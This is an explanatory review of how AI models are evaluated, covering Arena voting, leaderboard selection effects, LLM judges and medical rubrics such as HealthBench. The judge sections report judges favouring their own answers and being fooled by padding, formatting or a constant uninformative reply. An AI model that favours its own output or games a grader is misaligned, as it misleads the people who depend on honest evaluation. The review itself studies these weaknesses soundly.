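People's standards can change while the models stay the same. Some models on Arena never change, because the developer has frozen a dated version or because the weights are public. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes cast on pairs of such models between May 2023 and August 2024.

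The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It increased in all fourteen pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But when voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A voter sees two answers of quality $q_A$ and $q_B$ and has a minimum standard $r$. The voter rejects both answers if

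$$\max(q_A,q_B) < r$$

and otherwise picks the better one. Suppose the answers are worth 6 and 5 to the voter. With a standard of 4, the voter picks A. With a standard of 7, the voter rejects both, but would still say that A is better if pressed. The choice between A and B doesn't depend on $r$, so it can stay the same while the standard rises.

The stronger model's share needn't stay exactly the same, because a higher standard also changes which battles end with a winner. Its estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13, so it could have drifted by up to about 2 points over the seven and a half months of 2024 in the data. A shift that small wouldn't matter for most comparisons, but it could affect two models that are almost level.

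Harder prompts could also make voters reject more answers. Chen and colleagues controlled for the prompt's language and seven indicators of difficulty, and the rise in rejections remained, even on easy English prompts. The data didn't include the prompts themselves, so these controls could have missed some change in what people asked.

Individual voters became harsher over time, so the rise wasn't just the result of new people joining. The data identify voters by network address, so some "individuals" may be several people. Newcomers in 2024 were already harsher in their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. This fits the idea that people learn what to expect from AI in general, including from models they use elsewhere.

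These results suggest that relative votes are better than ratings for comparing models over time. If a model's average rating falls from one year to the next, the model may have got worse or the raters may have become pickier, and it's impossible to tell which from the ratings alone. Training data has the same problem, because a 5 out of 7 given in 2023 may not mean the same as one given in 2024. One solution is to keep showing raters a few unchanged models and measure everything else against them. When Chen and colleagues used other models to estimate each month's change in raters' standards and subtracted it, the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes for a model fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

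Relative votes also have a drawback, since they can't show whether either answer was good enough. By August 2024, the average model on Arena had an expected score of 78% against the average model from May 2023, a large gain by leaderboard standards. Yet voters rejected both answers in 20.6% of battles, compared with 19.4% at the start.

### Choosing which model to enter

Developers often train several versions of a model before choosing one to release, and Arena lets them test these versions under anonymous names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that this distorted the ranking, because a few large companies could test many versions and publish only the best score. The researchers recorded battles on the site from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs.

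Publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's strength even when the versions are identical. If each score has a standard error of $s$, the highest of $N$ scores will on average be too high by

$$s \times m_N, \qquad m_2\approx0.56,\quad m_{10}\approx1.54,\quad m_{27}\approx2.0$$

With 1,000 votes for each version, $s$ is about 11 points. The best of ten identical versions would then look about 17 points better than it is, and the best of 27 about 22 points better.

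Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling Arena. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical models were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can discard the lower of two scores benefits from the margin of error.

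The size of the benefit is less certain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. LMArena objected that these numbers came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which falls to zero as new votes arrive. The formula gives about 14 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, so LMArena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the effect of luck.

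But real versions differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 11. The best of ten would on average score 35 points above the typical version. About 8 of those points are luck and would disappear with fresh votes, while the other 27 reflect a real preference among Arena's voters. LMArena considers selecting this version a good thing, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it is good depends on whether other users want what Arena's voters want.

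Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025 is the best-known case where this went wrong. A version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, the public model was more concise and lacked the lively, emoji-filled answers that had done well on the leaderboard. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, said that Meta's version appeared to have been optimised for human approval, and changed its policy.

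Voters probably liked the experimental model's answers, and its high score wasn't a statistical fluke. The ranking misled people because it was for a different model from the one Meta had released, and because part of the experimental model's appeal seems to have come from style.

Developers can also learn what Arena voters prefer from the site's data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, partly because Arena showed their models more often. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of Arena data. When the share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the gains on other tasks were limited.

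LMArena pointed out that a language model judges the answers in ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. This is a fair objection to the exact figure, but training on the kind of prompts a test uses is still quite likely to help with that test.

The two sides also gave different figures for the share of open models, about 9% from Singh and colleagues and 40.9% from LMArena. Most of the gap arises because the lower figure counts only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues list models with only their weights public separately, at 29.7%, which brings their total to 38.6%. LMArena also denied favouring large companies and said that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, under a policy published in March 2024.

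Both sides had a stake in the dispute. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had several authors who worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models on Arena and thought the site showed them too rarely. LMArena was defending its own product.

A less noticed complaint is that models disappear from Arena. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Two models that never face each other can be compared only through shared opponents. If Arena stops showing old models, comparing them with new ones relies on battles with different prompts and, as Chen and colleagues later showed, on voters with different standards.

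Arena has since changed several rules. It keeps a public list of retired models, and since September 2025 it has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its release. A developer who wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

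These rules should catch another case like Llama 4, and fresh votes reduce the part of a score that comes from luck. Both do less to stop developers from selecting the versions that best suit Arena voters' tastes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, still lets developers test several versions and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results and conversations with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

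In July 2026, Arena also began using reward models trained on millions of its users' votes to rank models, according to its *Product Changelog*. This avoids the wait for new votes, but any bias in the old ones is likely to carry over into the rankings.

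## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often replace human raters with a language model, called an LLM judge, such as GPT-4 in AlpacaEval. A judge can grade thousands of answers overnight, so it could in principle catch errors that hurried raters miss. But researchers usually decide whether to trust a judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters, and a judge that makes the same mistakes as the raters can pass that check.

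### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

For a pairwise comparison, the evaluator gives the judge a prompt containing the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt, which instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, and ignore the answers' order and length. The judge writes a short explanation and then gives its verdict (A, B or a tie) in a fixed format that a program can read.

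Telling a model to ignore the order of the answers doesn't ensure that it will, so careful evaluators run each comparison twice, swapping the answers the second time. They count a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times, and otherwise record a tie. With a large sample, they can save money by running each comparison once with the answers in random order. They then turn the verdicts into win rates or Bradley–Terry scores, as they would with human votes.

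A judge can also score one answer at a time. Comparing 20 models in pairs takes 190 comparisons per question, or 380 if each pair is judged in both orders, while scoring them takes 20 calls. But scores can miss small differences between answers and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

### How agreement with people became the test

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the case for using language models in place of human raters. MT-Bench's two-part questions cover eight categories, including writing, roleplay and maths. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. Most of the questions had no reference answer. The researchers wanted a cheap way to predict which answers people would prefer, and agreement with people is the right test for that.

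The table shows how often GPT-4 agreed with a human rater on the first part of each question, and how often two human raters agreed with each other.

| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|
| Ties and split verdicts left out | 85% | 81% |
| Ties and split verdicts included | 66% | 63% |

Papers still cite the first row as evidence that model judges are as reliable as people, but it leaves out about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4's judgments and human ones. Agreement was also close to 100% when one model was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were similar, which is when an evaluator most needs help.

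A judge can agree with human raters more often than they agree with each other just by having typical tastes, so GPT-4's higher figure doesn't mean that it judged better than a person. If each rater picks the majority's favourite 89% of the time, two raters will agree about 80% of the time, while a judge that always picks the majority's favourite will agree with a rater 89% of the time.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its explanation. The raters considered it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The votes alone don't reveal whether the explanations pointed out things the raters had missed or were simply persuasive.

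Researchers still validate judges in much the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports 86.7% agreement between its judge and human annotators, compared with 88.9% between the annotators themselves.

### What agreement can't detect

Zheng and colleagues expected GPT-4 to match people's preferences partly because developers often train such models with RLHF. But if people reward confident errors, a model trained on their choices may learn to reward those errors too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly predicts that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations will inherit the raters' biases. Comparing such a judge with similar raters is circular, because any error they share counts as a success.

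Suppose a judge and a group of raters compare 100 pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong in each pair. In 70 pairs, the wrong answer has an obvious flaw, so the raters pick the correct one. In the other 30, the wrong answer is fluent and confident, and the raters pick it.

| | Judge picks the correct answer | Judge picks the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Raters pick the correct answer | 62 | 8 |
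| Raters pick the wrong answer | 7 | 23 |

The judge and the raters agree on 85 pairs, but on 23 of these both picked the wrong answer. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be wrong on only about nine pairs and would agree on about 58. A perfect judge would agree with the raters on 70 pairs, so a researcher who chose the judge with the higher agreement would reject the perfect one.

More generally, if the raters are right a share $r$ of the time, the judge is right a share $j$ of the time, and they agree a share $a$ of the time, then

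$$|j-r| \le 1-a$$

If a judge model agrees with human raters 85% of the time, its accuracy can differ from theirs by up to 15 points. If the raters are right 70% of the time, the judge's accuracy could be anywhere from 55% to 85%. High agreement implies high accuracy when the raters are nearly always right, as when they check whether a summary mentions Didier Drogba. Evaluators go wrong when they treat a preference vote as if it were this kind of check.

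Model labels can also replace human labels almost entirely. For the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the researchers tuned a strong model until its scores were within 0.3 of human scores on average, then used its labels as the ground truth for 39 of 54 sets of test material. They concede that their paper argues against this arrangement, but say the alternative was to have no benchmark.

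### Faults of the judges' own

Language model judges also make mistakes that people may not share. To measure how the order of answers affects judgments, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then showed each pair of very similar answers to three judges in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favours the first answer | Favours the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
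| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

This was a hard test, because some of the answers were practically indistinguishable. Claude was partly biased towards the label "Assistant A", since renaming the assistants cut its preference for the first answer to 11.2%. Adding three examples of good judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that a consistent judge isn't necessarily accurate.

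The same study tested whether judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. The researchers considered this inconclusive because the judges also favoured some other models and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites later research showing that judges do recognise and favour their own output, and adds that the cause may be familiarity with that kind of text. If so, using a judge from another company may not remove the bias, because models trained on similar data can write alike.

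Judges can also favor style over substance. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, strongly prefers bold text, and Zhang and colleagues found cases where formatting led GPT-4 to choose the answer with worse content. To test the effect of padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists and added a reworded copy of each list. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Correcting win rates for length reduces the benefit of padding but does not prevent other exploits. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that a program that returned the same uninformative text for every prompt could achieve high win rates on automated benchmarks, including AlpacaEval.

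### Judges tested against facts and correct answers

Liu and colleagues used the RoSE summarization benchmark for an early test that didn't depend on overall preference. They checked how well automatic measures predicted the share of reference facts that workers had found in each summary. The measures included GPTScore and G-Eval, which use GPT models to score text and had agreed well with earlier human ratings. The table gives Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two measures put every pair of items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.

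| Measure | Individual CNN/DailyMail summaries | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.468 | 0.788 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.274 | 0.779 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.164 | 0.412 |
| GPTScore | 0.129 | 0.636 |

If ties are ignored, these correlations mean that ROUGE-1, which counts matching words, put about 73% of pairs of summaries in the right order, compared with 64% for G-Eval with GPT-4. GPT-4 was about as good as ROUGE-1 at ranking whole systems, but no better. ROUGE has an advantage because the fact lists came from the same references it uses. The judges are also early 2023 models, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would do.

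It isn't enough to say that a measure agrees with humans, because the agreement can depend on what researchers asked the humans to do. Across the twelve fine-tuned systems in the same data, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.840 with ratings from people who compared summaries with the reference and −0.212 with ratings from people who judged them against the article.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested language models as judges on questions with known answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Each of the resulting 350 pairs had one correct and one incorrect answer, both written by GPT-4o, so style offered the judge little help. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

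| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

A judge that picked an answer at random and stuck to it when the order was reversed would score 50%, while one that picked at random for each order would score 25%. GPT-4o was therefore more consistent than random picking but not much better at finding the correct answer. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did far better except on knowledge questions, presumably because extra reasoning helps less when the judge doesn't know the relevant fact.

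Models were about as accurate at judging answers as they were at answering the questions themselves. GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge and 54.6% when answering. Newer models solve far more problems, so they would probably do much better on these pairs, but they also have to judge answers from newer models. Models may be particularly bad at judging their own mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score as a judge fell to 44.8% on a second set of pairs made from its own answers.

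More recent studies still find serious errors. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B mark two smaller models' answers to exam questions with known solutions. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. Both judges marked Gemma 3's answers much less accurately than Qwen 2.5's. Neither judge was among the strongest models of 2026, but evaluators often choose cheaper judges.

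Combining several judges helps less than it seems it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority label from 100 human annotators. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, a panel of $k$ judges carries as much information as

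$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

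The majority label can be wrong, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings. But the models also shared a tendency to report contradictions where people didn't. Other work has found similar overlap. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, yet the judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), when one model misjudged answers to health questions, three other judges repeated its verdicts 55.8% of the time, about twice the rate expected from independent errors. A unanimous verdict from a panel of models is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently.

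Judges seem to do better on narrower questions. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three current judges agreed with human annotators 80% to 95% of the time on whether claims in search answers were supported. The weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, made most of its errors by accepting unsupported claims, so it would make a search engine look more reliable than it is.

### Reference answers

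A reference answer saves the judge from having to solve the problem while reading someone else's attempt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, presented in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve some of these problems by itself, but the answers it was grading misled it. When it was told to solve the problem before grading, failures fell to six, although it often copied mistakes from those answers. When it solved the problem in a separate conversation and was then given that solution as a reference, failures fell to three.

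Giving a judge a reference answer only works if the reference is right and the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with different ones and told judges to mark against whatever reference they received. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy in following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Some of the replacements were absurd, such as naming someone who wasn't a footballer as the best goalkeeper, so ignoring them isn't entirely unreasonable. With plausible replacements, accuracy was 77.1%.

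The problem matters in practice when a fact has changed since the judge's training. Lee and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation of LLM judges, but their results suggest it isn't. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% with the absurd replacements, and a reasoning version of one Qwen model did much better than the ordinary version. References also can't help much with open-ended requests.

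### More specific criteria

Asking about one quality at a time makes a judge's task clearer. Li, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators*, found that GPT-3.5's overall scores matched human scores better when it first considered each criterion separately. It judged fluency well but missed simple logical errors in maths solutions, so asking precise questions didn't make up for abilities it lacked. It was also poor at choosing criteria. Across 252 varied tasks, experts rejected 79% of its proposed criteria as unnecessary.

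Li and colleagues also let people edit GPT-3.5's draft evaluations, which raised agreement between the human raters from 0.64 to 0.71. Some of that increase may reflect better evaluation, but people who start from the same draft will tend to agree even when the draft is wrong. The researchers warn that drafts could suppress legitimate differences of opinion.

Detailed instructions can bring small judge models' ratings much closer to those of humans. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, replaced a short description of toxicity with the full guidelines that human annotators had used. Agreement with the annotators rose from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B and from −0.54 to 0.64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama had partly been using the scale upside down, and the longer instructions seem to have corrected this. But the same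 change had mixed effects on ratings of bias and personalisation, so evaluators need to test each criterion. The study used human ratings as its only standard, so it can't show whether the guidelines made the judges more accurate where the annotators were wrong.

### Calibration and corrected error bars

Evaluators can also measure a judge's errors on a sample with human labels and adjust its results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to do this for judges that mark answers as correct or incorrect. Let $q_1$ be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $q_0$ the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average accept a share

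$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

of its answers. Rearranging this gives the corrected accuracy:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.7. A model that is right half the time gets a raw score of 60%, because the judge accepts many of its wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time gets 84%. The 40-point difference in accuracy becomes 24 points in the raw scores, and the correction restores it to 40.

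The confidence interval has to include uncertainty about the judge as well as about the model. With $n$ answers marked by the judge, and human labels for $m_1$ correct and $m_0$ incorrect answers, the variance is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

For a model that is right half the time, 100 human labels of each kind leave a 95% interval of about 9 points either way, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge in this example. Using the same 200 labels to grade the model directly would give about 7 points, so this judge would add cost without improving precision. A judge that is equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers has to be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can give a narrower interval than human labels alone, even in the most favourable case.

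Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Arena votes, and none beat human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which was easier to judge, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini did. The correction still reduced bias on Arena, where the team treated human votes as the truth.

Evaluators can save money by measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every model, but this assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on each model's answers. In the biology test, Fiedler found that reusing one model's error rates increased the two judges' estimates in favor of the wrong model from 12.7 and 11.5 points to 33.0 and 21.8. The correction divides by $q_0+q_1-1$, which was only 0.09 for Mistral Large's marking of Gemma's answers, so small mismatches in the error rates had large effects. A different correction, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly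 put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models. This is sensible, but the error rates are measured against human labels, which can themselves be wrong. Suppose one model wrote all the correct answers in the earlier example of 100 pairs. The judge would give it a win rate of 69%, and the raters would give it 70%. Calibrating the judge on the raters' votes would raise its estimate only to 70%, whereas a judge that could recognise the correct answers would have given 100%.

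## Scoring separate, checkable criteria

Evaluators can reduce raters' errors by asking easier questions, such as whether an answer mentions a given fact, whether a source supports a given claim, or whether the answer meets a stated requirement, instead of which answer is better. This is targeted evaluation, in which evaluators state in advance which quality they are measuring and ask only about that quality. The people who write the criteria still have to choose the questions and decide how much each one counts, so part of the judgement moves to them from the raters.

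### Turning facts into questions

Zhang and colleagues rescored some of the articles in the summarization experiment with QAPyramid, which refines Atomic Content Units (ACUs) by defining the units more consistently and giving credit for part of a fact. Suppose the reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine, and the summary says only that the vaccine took 30 years to develop. The summary gets no credit for the ACU "British firm developed the vaccine". QAPyramid uses separate questions for who developed something and what they developed, so the summary earns credit for the second.

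Software first finds the verbs in the reference, about 7.6 on average. For each verb, a crowd worker writes up to five short questions and answers them from the sentence. Two other workers then decide whether each question is valid and answer it independently. They agreed 90.7% of the time, and the team kept only the questions that both accepted. This produced 17 question–answer pairs per reference, compared with 11 ACUs. Three workers then mark whether a system's summary contains each pair, and the majority decides. Their agreement was 0.74, close to the 0.75 for ACUs, and the method doesn't need experts to write the units.

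Workers earned $0.32 for writing the questions about one verb and $0.20 for checking those questions against one summary. At these rates, writing the questions for one reference costs about $2.40 before verification, and having three workers check one summary costs about $4.60. Checking ten systems' summaries of 50 articles would cost around $2,300. The team had written questions for 500 articles but could afford to check summaries of only 50.

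In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a verb, and ACUs would have missed this partial credit. But because the method relies on verbs, the software found nothing in "Lewis Hamilton over half-a-second clear of team-mate Nico Rosberg", and the researchers had to write questions for sentences like this themselves. Information that goes with several verbs can also earn credit several times.

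The questions need to be written only once per dataset, so most of the continuing work is checking the summaries. When GPT-4o did the checking, given five worked examples, it put 44 of the 45 pairs of systems in the same order as the human checkers did. When a model also wrote the questions, 39 pairs matched, compared with 35 for ROUGE-1. GPT-4o had an advantage in the first test because it answered the same questions as the human checkers.

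Such fine units may be unnecessary if the aim is only to rank systems. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (Nawrath, Nowak et al., 2024) compared human-written units, units written by GPT-4, and the sentences of the reference summary. A smaller language model did the checking each time. The table shows how closely each method's scores correlated with scores from human checkers.

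| Unit | Whole systems, short summaries | Individual short summaries | Individual long summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

Splitting the reference into sentences takes no extra work, and the resulting units ranked the systems almost as well as human-written ones. They did much worse than human-written units on individual summaries of about 20 words. The checking model was trained on human-written units, which gives those units some advantage.

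### Checking claims against a source

Checking a summary against a list of facts from a reference shows what the summary left out, but not whether it added something false. To find false statements, an evaluator has to split the summary into claims and look for evidence for each one. Zhang and colleagues note that their method could also work in this direction, with questions written from the summary and checked against the article.

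Many answers have no single source to check against. The Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) uses a language model to split an answer into claims, search for evidence on each one and decide whether the results support it. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version on 380 answers to health questions, each with one planted error. It picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of cases and judged it unsupported in 87.5% of those, catching about 78% overall. This is more impressive because the study used only answers whose scores on an ordinary rubric hadn't changed when the error was added.

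However, the evaluator also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these flags may be correct, because OpenAI's o3 wrote the answers and nobody verified them. Others probably mark true claims for which the search found no support. The number of flagged claims isn't a usable error rate until someone checks a sample of the flags. Farrow and colleagues considered a more reliable checker that uses a collection of clinical texts, but rejected it because of the cost.

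### How rubrics turn criteria into a score

A rubric is a list of specific criteria, often weighted, against which an evaluator marks one output. Rubrics can cover more than factual accuracy. A medical rubric, for example, can require the model to ask for missing information or recommend emergency care.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known example. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. Each conversation averages about 11 criteria. Most apply only to that conversation, while 34 "consensus" criteria recur across many. Each criterion carries positive points if it describes something a good answer does and negative points if it describes something a good answer avoids. A language model,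 GPT-4.1, reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not met.

There are several ways to combine the marks. One common formula, where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader marks it as met, is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer earns points both for what it includes and for the errors it avoids. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for useful content and 4 points for avoiding dangerous advice. An answer with all the content and the dangerous advice scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. A safe answer with half the content scores 9 out of 14, or 64%. If avoiding dangerous advice were worth 8 points, the scores would be 56% and 72%, and the safe answer would score higher. Choosing between 4 and 8 points means judging how much useful content makes up for dangerous advice, but a reader who sees only the final percentage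 can't see that judgement.

*GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for weighting one element above another. GAPS instead generates its criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to trace to its evidence. But guidelines don't include point values for omissions.

Some newer benchmarks limit how far strengths can make up for a serious failure. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) marks each conversation from 1 to 5 on several dimensions and lists failures that force a mark of 1, however good the rest is. PhysicianBench has 100 tasks involving electronic health records. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a run succeeds only if it passes both a program's check of the records and a rubric-based assessment of the reasoning. These rules are suited to deciding whether a model is safe to use, but they discard information about how much better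 one passing model is than another.

### How well physicians agree on the marks

Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 marks that physicians gave for the consensus criteria. Physicians who marked the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree only about 35% of the time. On the scale where ACUs reached 0.75, the physicians' agreement works out at a little under 0.4.

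A separate criterion can still be hard to check. For example, whether an answer hedges appropriately is partly a matter of opinion. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites older research on educational assessment, which found that vague criteria can lead raters to rely on their overall impressions. Criteria written for a single conversation are usually more specific than the consensus criteria, so physicians may agree on them more often.

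Replacing unusually harsh or lenient physicians wouldn't improve agreement much, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in marks. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular answer or on chance. The odds of disagreement were about 2.6 times as high when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Writing fuller test cases might therefore improve agreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

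Macro-F1 measures the automated grader's agreement with physicians by averaging its success at identifying met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, about as well as the physicians matched each other. A grader that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.43. Comparing a grader with physicians can't detect errors that they share.

Asking about qualities separately doesn't ensure that raters judge them separately. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a study in which physicians compared model answers with answers that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher on every quality assessed, including accuracy, communication and completeness. The model's answers may have been better in every respect, but physicians who liked an answer overall may also have scored it higher on each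 quality.

### Current scores

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which has 525 cases based on questions from clinicians and adjusts scores for length. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, gives these results:

| Model | Length-adjusted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
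| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

If scores on individual cases have a standard deviation of 35 points, each average has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of neighbouring models is uncertain. OpenAI also ran the Claude models itself and used GPT-5.4, its own model, as the grader. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused a question, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5.1's score partly reflects Opus 5's answers.

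OpenAI's network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example answers. OpenAI uses their feedback both to improve ChatGPT's responses and to set the criteria for measuring progress. That is a reasonable way to build a medical assistant, but if these physicians tend to overlook something, training and evaluation may both miss it.

### Errors that no criterion mentions

Farrow and colleagues tested whether rubrics detect serious medical errors. They took answers by o3 and had another model add a single error to each, such as a wrong dose or a missed reason not to prescribe a drug. A program confirmed that the rest of the answer was unchanged, and a language model checked that the error was present and could affect treatment. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, then examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they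 said the error would change the diagnosis or how the patient was managed.

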